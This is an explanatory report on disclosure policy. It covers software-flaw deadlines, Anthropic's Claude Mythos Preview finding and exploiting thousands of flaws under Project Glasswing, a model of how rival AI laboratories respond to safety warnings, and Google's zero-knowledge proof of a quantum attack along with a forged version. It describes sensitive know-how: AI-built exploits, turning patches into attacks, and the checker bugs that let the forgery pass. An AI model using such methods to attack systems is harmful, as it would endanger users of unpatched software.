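
Delay is justified when somebody is building a defence and the secret is likely to last until the defence is ready. The length of the delay should depend on how long the defence takes to build. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo was instead meant to keep competitors from benefiting. Researchers who worry about losing credit can place the work in a private, time-stamped archive, as Wasil and colleagues recommend, and prove later that they had it first. If the defence is unfinished at the deadline, the laboratory should have to justify any further delay to reviewers who did not approve the original one.

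## Claude Mythos Preview and the reporting of software flaws

People who find flaws in software have worked with deadlines of this kind for decades. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) distinguish two practices in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. In *full disclosure*, the finder publishes everything immediately, while in *coordinated disclosure* the finder tells the software's developer privately and publishes later, which leaves time for a fix. Economists studied how long this delay should be at a time when finding flaws took scarce human skill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of flaws in a few weeks.

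### Why finders set a deadline

The vendor (the company that makes the software) has little reason to hurry if the finder of a flaw never publishes it, but immediate publication tells attackers about a flaw that nobody can yet fix. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this choice by having a public body set a deadline for publication, after which the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, because patching faster costs it more and it bears only part of its customers' losses. Publication brings more attacks, and the vendor bears part of the resulting losses, so the threat of publication can make it patch sooner.

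In a simplified version, patching within t days costs the vendor k/t dollars. Until the patch arrives, attackers who find the flaw on their own do a dollars of harm a day, and the vendor bears a share s of it. Minimising the costs gives two dates:

- best patch date for society = √(k/a)
- date the vendor prefers if nobody publishes = √(k/(s × a))

Suppose k is 3.6 million, a is $1,000 and s is one-quarter, and that publishing before a patch exists raises the harm to $10,000 a day.

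| Finder publishes | Vendor patches | Cost of patching | Harm from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| After 90 days | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| After 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| At once | Day 38 | $95,000 | $380,000 | $475,000 |

The 60-day deadline works because, at that point, another day's delay would save the vendor about $1,000 in patching costs but add $2,500 to its share of the harm. A two-week deadline would fail because the vendor would still take 38 days to release a patch, and attackers would have the details for the last 24.

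Arora and his co-authors also found that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. The deadline should be shorter if some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) examines whether vendors respond to publication. It combines records from CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, with records from the website SecurityFocus, and compares flaws that became public before the vendor had a patch with flaws that did not. It estimates that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on a given day. If the chance were 1% a day without publication, publication would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source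 developers were quicker than companies that keep their code private. However, people may publish early when a flaw is already attracting attention, and that attention could also speed up the patch.

Finders set different deadlines for publishing flaws. CERT/CC chose 45 days in 2000, while the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, has traditionally allowed 120. Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days, and since 2021 has held back the details for another 30 if the vendor patches in time. In 2025 it began naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Anthropic's policy is 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes first.

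### How often two people find the same flaw

A deadline is safe only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw before it expires. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of about 200 secret attack programs and the flaws they used, estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records of more than 4,300 flaws and found that 15% to 20% were discovered at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

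The studies' results probably differ because of what each one counted. The RAND collection came from people who wanted flaws that would stay secret, while many researchers seeking rewards search Android at the same time. At RAND's rate, the chance that somebody else will find and disclose a flaw within a 90-day deadline is 1.4%, far below the figure for Android. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept it secret.

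AI probably makes repeat discovery more common, because many people can point the same model at the same code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers gave each copy of the model a different file to search, partly so that the copies would not find the same flaw hundreds of times. According to the security company VulnCheck, another company, AISLE, found a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, and helped to fix it well before Anthropic reported it. By late summer, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had counted 18 flaws that software maintainers patched before Anthropic's report arrived. He expected more such cases as unreported findings aged.

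### What Anthropic disclosed in April 2026

Carlini and his colleagues describe a simple search. They put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to test them. Another copy of the model then checked whether the reported flaw was real and important.

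One of the flaws had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records which slice each block of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 for blocks not yet assigned to a slice. Ordinary video never has that many slices, but an attacker could build a frame with 65,536 of them, so that one slice was also numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then write outside its allotted memory and crash. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the problem.

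The search was also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted a connection. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ability to build complete attacks worried Anthropic most, more than the ability to find flaws. The company announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Under *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some partners had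 already used the model for several weeks.

Anthropic disclosed different layers to different people, and treated the model separately from the flaws:

| Layer | The model | The flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Everyone, on 7 April | Everyone learned of "thousands"; each maintainer learns of a specific flaw when Anthropic reports it |
| Quality | Everyone, on 7 April, through test scores and costs | Everyone, through a severity rating published after the report |
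| Method | Everyone learned how to run the search; Anthropic kept the training method secret | The maintainer first, and the public after the deadline |
| Artefact | About 50 organisations by April, about 150 more from June, vetted professionals from October | The public gets only a digital fingerprint of the attack code at first |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the June expansion. In October the company opened its most capable models, including the later Mythos 5.1, to security professionals through three levels of access.

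The fingerprint is a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each document contains, including the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the attack code. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date. The program's name becomes public when the deadline expires.

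Hashes let Anthropic claim credit for a discovery without helping attackers and stop it from rewriting the claim later, but they don't show that a flaw is real. On 7 April more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders had to take most of the headline claim on trust. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that rival laboratories also learned from the announcement, and that OpenAI widened its own access programme for defenders soon afterwards.

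### Flaws found, reported and fixed

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. The first count of reports and patches for those projects is in a mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2026), and Anthropic (2026) published the later count on its dashboard.

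| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

The later figures include flaws found by other Claude models. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patched flaws by about three.

VulnCheck's November review found fewer fixes, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The total nearly matches the 5,087 on the dashboard, so the ledger probably still lists some 400 patched flaws only as reported. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in the summer and suspected that nobody had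 checked the ledger properly.

Most candidates never reached a maintainer because people have to check them first. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the roughly 6,000 confirmed flaws to maintainers by this route. It sent them another 3,225 findings without the outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates or problems that maintainers would not fix, but a list of the rest would be dangerous if stolen.

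Some confirmed flaws are not serious. In an early sample of 198 reports, human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and agreed that 62% of them were. Garrity compared the ratings of flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos, one of which was a real security flaw.

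Flaws were fixed much faster when the organization that found them also owned the code. Mozilla used Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser, and found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers. Several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. At launch, Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can also help with writing patches, but they don't pay volunteers to review them.

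The surge went well beyond Anthropic's programme. More than 100,000 flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited also doubled, from roughly 700 to roughly 1,400. The 2026 figure could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the most recently recorded flaws.

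### How soon other models caught up

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model a step up from its predecessors. The model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Its lead over other laboratories was short, since OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, part of the same jump in ability, in the same month.

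Other models had some of this ability in April. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The evidence that Mythos Preview is ahead is stronger for producing attacks than for finding flaws. Anthropic tested it and the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

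Restricting the model therefore gave defenders a few weeks before the public could use a similar model with a company's safeguards. Because open-weight models lag, defenders had about half a year before anyone could download a similar model without safeguards. By 22 May those few weeks had passed, and Anthropic knew of only 97 patches. Partners with their own engineers could do a lot in a few weeks, but many volunteers had not yet received a report.

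### From patch to attack

Mozilla had already patched the Firefox flaws in that test. Attackers can exploit a patched flaw by comparing the old code with the new and working out what the replaced lines let them do on machines that haven't been updated. This used to take an expert days or weeks, which gave most users time to install the update. A model can now do much of the work cheaply, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

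Suppose users take 30 days on average to install a patch, and the number still unprotected falls by the same percentage each day. The average user is then exposed for 11 days if attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into an attack, and for 29 days if they need only one. The customary delay of 30 or 45 days between the patch and the full details now gives less protection, especially for open-source software, where anyone can read the patch.

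In the simplified model, this adds the same harm no matter when the patch appears, so it doesn't change the best deadline, but it does make quick installation more valuable. A vendor that publishes its code should try to send users the update before it publishes the repaired lines, or at the same time.

It also raises the older question of whether a flaw that attackers would never have found is worth patching. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure as a game, in which disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when a hacker can search for unknown flaws cheaply. If searching is expensive, the update reveals a flaw that would probably have stayed hidden, which harms users who don't install it. If searching is cheap, keeping the flaw secret doesn't protect users for long. The OpenBSD search cost less than $1,000 per finding, which strengthens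 the case for patching and disclosing.

### Deadlines when finding outruns fixing

AI creates reasons both to shorten and to lengthen the deadline for patching a reported flaw. It helps attackers find flaws on their own, which is a reason to demand patches sooner. It also greatly increases the number of reports maintainers receive, so fixing any one flaw quickly means neglecting more of the others.

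If independent discovery in the earlier example becomes four times as harmful, at $4,000 a day, a patch in 30 days would be best for society. But the vendor would take 38 days even if the finder had published at once, so 38 days is the best deadline the vendor will meet. If the backlog also makes faster patching four times as expensive, that deadline rises to 76 days, longer than the original 60 even though the software has become more dangerous. The total cost of the flaw rises from the original $120,000 to about $493,000.

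The threat of publication also becomes somewhat less effective. It works because publication makes delay much worse for a vendor, but publication makes less difference when attackers can find the flaw anyway. The threat may not work at all on a volunteer. A maintainer who can fix one serious flaw every two weeks can fix six in 90 days, so if ten reports arrive on the same day, four will miss the deadline regardless of the threat.

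Several hundred flaws probably outlasted the 90-day limit. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, so the limit had passed for all of them by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, more than 900 would remain. Some of these were duplicates or withdrawn reports, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. When a flaw outlasts the limit, Anthropic has a poor choice between publishing an attack on unpatched software and showing maintainers that the deadline is flexible. VulnCheck complained in June about how much freedom the policy leaves to adjust deadlines.

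A single deadline for every flaw suits this situation badly. Finders could keep short deadlines for companies that can hire more engineers. They could agree with volunteer projects on how fast to send reports, starting with the severe flaws that other people's models are most likely to find. Slower reporting has a drawback, because a flaw waiting on Anthropic's list is no safer from independent discovery than one waiting on a maintainer's. A finder that wants faster patches from volunteers would do better to reduce their work by sending a tested patch with each report and paying someone to review it.

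## How a rival laboratory reads a safety warning

A warning about a dangerous AI capability also reaches the developer's competitors, as Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. If a rival responds by starting its next training run sooner, the warning adds to the danger it describes. Ding uses a mathematical model to work out when this happens and when a warning still does more good than harm.

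### One warning, two audiences

Laboratory A has tested its AI system and may have found verifiable evidence of a danger. It also knows whether its research is *advanced*, meaning that it has passed an important technical milestone, and its rival, laboratory B, does not. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. The model has three steps:

1. If A has evidence, it decides whether to publish a warning. Publishing costs something, for example to remove details that would help attackers, and the cost varies from case to case.
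2. If A warns, defenders act, which makes an accident less likely. The warning proves that the danger exists but gives no direct information about A's progress.
3. B sees the warning, or the silence, and either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, which Ding calls *pursuit*. Pursuit makes an accident more likely.

A's *reporting return* is the benefit it gets from issuing a warning. Part of that benefit is a lower risk of an accident, which would hurt both laboratories. The rest is any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity.

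B learns from the warning that the danger is real, so rushing is riskier than it thought. B also learns that A is more likely to be advanced, which would give B more to gain from catching up. In Ding's example, the downside for B of speeding up after a warning is 6 units, half of it from the extra accident risk that the warning has confirmed. The benefit is 10 units if A is advanced and zero otherwise. Speeding up is therefore worthwhile if the chance that A is advanced is at least 60%.

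### Why advanced laboratories warn less often

Pursuit costs an advanced laboratory 3 units, because it has a valuable lead to lose, and any other laboratory only 1. This gives two rules:

- an advanced laboratory warns if cost of publishing < reporting return − 3 × chance of pursuit
- any other laboratory warns if cost of publishing < reporting return − 1 × chance of pursuit

In the example, 70% of the laboratories with evidence of a danger are advanced, and the cost of publishing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Suppose the reporting return is 4. If B never sped up, all of these laboratories would warn whenever publishing cost less than 4. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and B would want to speed up. If B always sped up, advanced laboratories would warn only when publishing cost less than 1, and the others would warn only when it cost less than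 3. Then 44% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and B would lose by speeding up.

The two sides' choices are consistent only if B speeds up after 60.6% of warnings. Advanced laboratories then publish 18% of their dangerous findings, and other laboratories publish 28%. At these rates, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so B gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

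Advanced laboratories still warn less often in a version of the model where B doesn't choose at random. In that version, whether B speeds up depends on how much it would cost, which A doesn't know.

In the model, silence never prompts a rival to pursue a dangerous capability, because four-fifths of projects have no dangerous finding to report. Flyorov could learn something from the American physicists' silence because he knew who would normally have been publishing.

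### How larger rewards can raise the risk

A government that wants more warnings could pay for them. The table shows how Ding's example changes as the reporting return rises. The last column compares accident risk with the risk in a world where nobody can issue warnings.

| Reporting return | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Pursuit after a warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
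|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 (safest reward) | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A larger reward draws in laboratories that would have stayed silent, and a higher proportion of them are advanced. This would make warnings a stronger sign of progress, but B responds by speeding up more often, which deters some advanced laboratories from publishing warnings. Up to a return of 6.6, the share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at exactly 60%. An official who checked only the number and quality of published warnings would think the subsidy was working and would miss the extra racing.

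Each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings reduce risk as long as B speeds up after fewer than three-quarters of them. At a return of 7, pursuit is certain, so each warning raises the chance of an accident by 1 point. The accident probability without warnings is 3.6%, and the overall changes are small because few projects produce a warning. Ding chose these numbers for illustration, so the switch from lowering risk to raising it matters more than the size of the changes.

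Compulsory publication would do even worse in this example. B would see every dangerous finding, know that 70% came from advanced laboratories, and always speed up. By the same arithmetic, accident risk would rise by 0.2 points.

In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk if there is no outside reward. A would suffer from an accident too, so it wouldn't benefit from publishing a warning that it expected to make one more likely. This reasoning fails if a warning protects A's own customers while the race endangers everyone else, or if warning is good for business. After the Mythos announcement, investors offered to back Anthropic at a valuation of $800 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The offers may have had more to do with Mythos itself than with the warning, but a laboratory that expects such offers might publish a warning even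 if doing so made an accident more likely.

### A confidential channel beside public warnings

Suppose A can also report its evidence to defenders without B finding out. In Ding's example, a confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3, and the reporting return is 3.75 instead of 4. Adding this option cuts pursuit after a public warning from 60.6% to 8.3% and increases the reduction in accident risk from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

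Pursuit falls so far because advanced laboratories can now report in confidence, which means giving up 0.25 units but avoiding the risk of losing 3. If the chance of pursuit were above 0.25/3, or 8.3%, every report from an advanced laboratory would be confidential. Public warnings would then come only from the other laboratories, and B would have no reason to pursue the research. At 8.3%, advanced laboratories make about a third of their reports in confidence, and the others make all of theirs in public. Advanced laboratories now report 31% of their dangerous findings, up from 18%.

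About four-fifths of the risk reduction comes from public warnings, which are now more common and provoke less racing. A confidential channel alone would reduce risk by only 0.125 points, because fewer defenders would hear of each danger.

The model assumes that the confidential channel never leaks. In the example, every confidential report comes from an advanced laboratory, so B would learn more about A's progress from a leaked report than from a public warning. If each report had a 10% chance of reaching B, pursuit after a public warning would rise to 18.3% and the risk reduction would shrink to 0.127 points. Laboratories would stop using a channel that leaked more than about half the time.

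It may be hard to find defenders who aren't also rivals. Google, for example, was a partner in Project Glasswing but develops competing AI models. A channel could give such a company the details of a flaw in its own product without revealing which model found it or what else that model can do.

Secrecy about progress can also make it harder for laboratories to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can sometimes keep each other to a safe pace, because each can respond when it sees the other speed up. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival notices. For example, if safety research advances at half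 the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly raced would gain three months' worth of full-speed work before its rival could react.

In Ding's model, withholding news from B is safe because B won't race unless it learns something that prompts it to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's restraint depends on watching the other. Confidential reporting therefore suits a specific finding, such as a flaw or a method of attack, better than it suits a laboratory's overall progress. Laboratories that had agreed to slow down would still need a way to check the capabilities of each other's unreleased models.

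### When news of progress discourages a rival

Ding assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were too large to close, learning of it would give B a reason to give up, and advanced laboratories would want to announce their progress. Ding cites two recent papers on this kind of deterrence. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) study when revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. They find that firms disclose these milestones when the discouraging effect is stronger.

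*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), an earlier version of the first paper, models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. How a firm reacts to its rival's first breakthrough depends on whether it has made one itself. In the simplest version, the firms can see each other's progress. If the patent is worth 1, effort costs half its square, and the interest rate is 10%, a firm without a breakthrough cuts its effort by 29% when its rival makes one. A firm that already has one raises its effort by 48%, because the two are now level.

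When firms can't see each other's progress, a firm reveals its breakthrough immediately only if the research is hard, because its rival will then probably be behind for a long time. If the research is easy, it never does. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other keeps any breakthrough of its own secret, because disclosure would only make the leader work harder.

Leaders may also stay silent because technical details can help a rival. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) describes how a leader may publish promising results to persuade a rival to quit, but keep very good ones secret because they would help the rival too much.

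Drug companies show both reactions. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, examined how they responded when competitors disclosed the start of early clinical trials. Companies invested less in the same area of medicine when the competitor was strong, and more when it was weak. The first result is the opposite of what Ding's model would predict, but a drug patent can keep competitors out for years. AI companies rarely have that protection, and several of them can sell similar models at once.

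Ding's assumption is therefore more plausible for the leading AI laboratories, whose models are often close in ability, than for a small company that could never afford to catch up or a laboratory whose lead is too large for rivals to close.

### How laboratories have reacted to each other's news

The clearest example of a laboratory reacting to a rival's progress comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company solved one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The company proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

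On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and began its own attempt the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the decision in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026): "We were curious if ours could do it too." A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first of them started. Company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*.

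The rumour was also wrong, because Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI still believed they had solved Navier–Stokes when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. A vague and exaggerated report that a result existed was enough to start a very large search.

The episode supports Ding's assumption that news of progress can prompt a rival to act, but OpenAI said it also wanted to test a much stronger model that it had been training since 28 August. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the mathematicians' work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models, so OpenAI may have received more than the rumour.

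The mathematics case also lacks half of Ding's model, because a fluid equation poses no danger that would make a rival hesitate. Without the extra accident risk in the example, B would speed up at a 30% chance that A was advanced, instead of 60%. OpenAI also redirected existing computers for only a few days, which is a much smaller step than bringing forward a training run.

The reaction to Mythos Preview did involve a danger, but is harder to interpret. A month after the announcement, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). But the company had started its access programme for defenders in February (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and giving defenders a better tool isn't pursuit in Ding's sense. Anthropic had also published test scores with its warning,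 so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

Experimental evidence fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also took account of their opponent's last move. The experiment shows how people respond to a known gap, but B has to guess whether there is one.

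### Data that would test the model

Researchers can't test Ding's claim about advanced laboratories from public warnings alone, because those warnings leave out the findings that laboratories withhold. Drug research offers some evidence that companies withhold results for competitive reasons. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* finds that companies become 13% less likely to report a trial's results after regulators approve a competitor's drug. To see whether advanced AI laboratories withhold more than others, an overseer would need confidential records of every safety evaluation, including those that never led to a warning.

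A change from voluntary to compulsory reporting would provide a second test. The model predicts that rivals react more strongly to compulsory reports, which advanced laboratories can't withhold. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) describes a similar change for drugs, a 2007 American law that required companies to disclose the design and results of clinical trials. A study of AI laboratories would also have to check whether they ran fewer evaluations once they had to report the results.

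The most useful evidence would be rivals' own plans for training runs and computing power. If a confidential channel cut pursuit from 61% to 8%, about ten public warnings before the change and ten after would probably be enough to show the difference, but detecting a fall of 0.024 points in accident risk would take millions of projects. The overseer would have to collect the plans before each warning, because a laboratory could later claim it had always intended to speed up.

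## Google's hidden quantum circuits: proving a result without revealing it

A warning about a dangerous result is only useful if people believe it. Researchers usually persuade people by publishing their evidence, but attackers can also use that evidence to repeat the work. In March 2026, researchers at Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with far fewer computing resources, but kept the quantum circuits secret. They supported the claim with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. AI developers could use the same method to support some of their own claims.

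### What Google withheld

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. Its security depends on a calculation that is hard to reverse. Anyone can add a point on a certain curve to itself k times, but with published methods an ordinary computer would take impossibly long to work out k, the owner's private key, from the result. A large enough quantum computer could find k with a method that the mathematician Peter Shor described in 1994, so defenders need to know how large the computer would have to be.

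The difficulty of breaking elliptic curve cryptography with a quantum computer depends largely on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates the attack needs. *Logical qubits* are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and *Toffoli gates* are elementary operations that account for most of the running time. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that the attack needs either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The earlier design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and about twice as many qubits. They also estimate that a suitable machine could find a Bitcoin private key about nine minutes after the owner revealed the matching public key in a transaction. Nobody can run the attack yet, because the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical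 qubits, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

The team had published its earlier designs for quantum attacks in full. This time it feared that a detailed design would help attackers, but that saying nothing would make owners of vulnerable systems think they had plenty of time. It compared the case to coordinated disclosure, where people who find security flaws often wait longer to publish those that are hard to fix. Announcing the numbers without evidence wouldn't have worked either, because cryptocurrency users might have dismissed them or panicked needlessly. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) adds that Google consulted the US government and urged other research teams to do the same.

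### What the proof established

The attack consists mostly of one operation, adding two points on the curve, which the computer repeats 28 times. The team therefore proved a claim about the circuit for that operation alone. It wrote a checking program that takes the secret circuit as input and does four things:

1. It calculates a hash of the circuit, which ties the proof to one fixed design.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs. Any change to the circuit changes the tests, so the team couldn't choose easy ones.
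3. It simulates the circuit on each input, compares the answer with the correct one and counts the gates. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit uses only operations that are cheap to imitate.
4. It stops with an error if any answer is wrong or the circuit is larger than claimed.

Software called a *zero-knowledge virtual machine* then turned the record of this run into a short proof. Anyone can use the proof to check that the program finished without an error on a circuit with that hash, but nobody can work out the circuit from it.

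The proof for the smaller of the two circuits gave limits of 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The cost of the whole attack follows from a standard formula, in which the second term covers looking up precalculated points:

- Toffoli gates in the full attack = 28 × (gates in one addition + 3 × 2^16)

This gives 81 million gates, within the announced 90 million.

The circuit doesn't have to be right every time, because an error on 1% of inputs makes the attack fail at most 1% of the time. A circuit that was wrong more often than that would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2^130. Five hundred tests would have been too few, because such a circuit could pass them all 0.7% of the time, and a cheat could make trivial changes to it until one version passed, after about 150 attempts.

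The proof didn't cover the nine-minute estimate, which also depends on assumptions about hardware. It revealed two features of the design, though both were standard in recent work. The proof itself relied on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could one day forge similar proofs.

The proof resolves half of the disclosure paradox, because the audience could learn how good the result was without receiving it. Of the layers of disclosure, Google revealed the result's existence and quality and withheld the method and the artefact. A zero-knowledge proof shows that what the developer wrote down works, which the hashes that Anthropic published for unpatched flaws could not show.

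### A forged proof with better numbers

In April the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that passed Google's verification. It described a circuit with 1,164 qubits, half as many operations as Google's and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the forgery exploited two bugs in the checking program.

The first bug was in the gate counter. The program didn't check that every instruction was of a valid type, so a carefully chosen invalid code made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The second bug let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output, which erased the qubit. Real gates of this kind can't erase anything, and that restriction is much of what makes quantum circuits hard to design. The forged circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates.

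Google fixed the program and its proof, and the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. But nobody could have told the forgery from a genuine proof by examining it, so until the fix, anyone who accepted the March proof was in effect trusting Google not to have cheated.

Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. A bug could be in any of these, as well as in Google's own code. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in zero-knowledge virtual machines, some of which secure billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The developers have since fixed the flaws.

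The checking program can be public even when the circuit is secret, and Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published and documented its program. A developer that plans to rely on such a proof should release the checker first, pay outsiders to attack it, and publish the proof once they stop finding bugs.

### The reproduction

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, posted two complete circuits with their code. The table compares the designs in his paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), with Google's. The last column applies the formula above.

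| Design | Qubits | Toffoli gates in one addition | Toffoli gates in the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits and, for the full attack, about 10% fewer gates. They passed a similar test on 10,000 random inputs.

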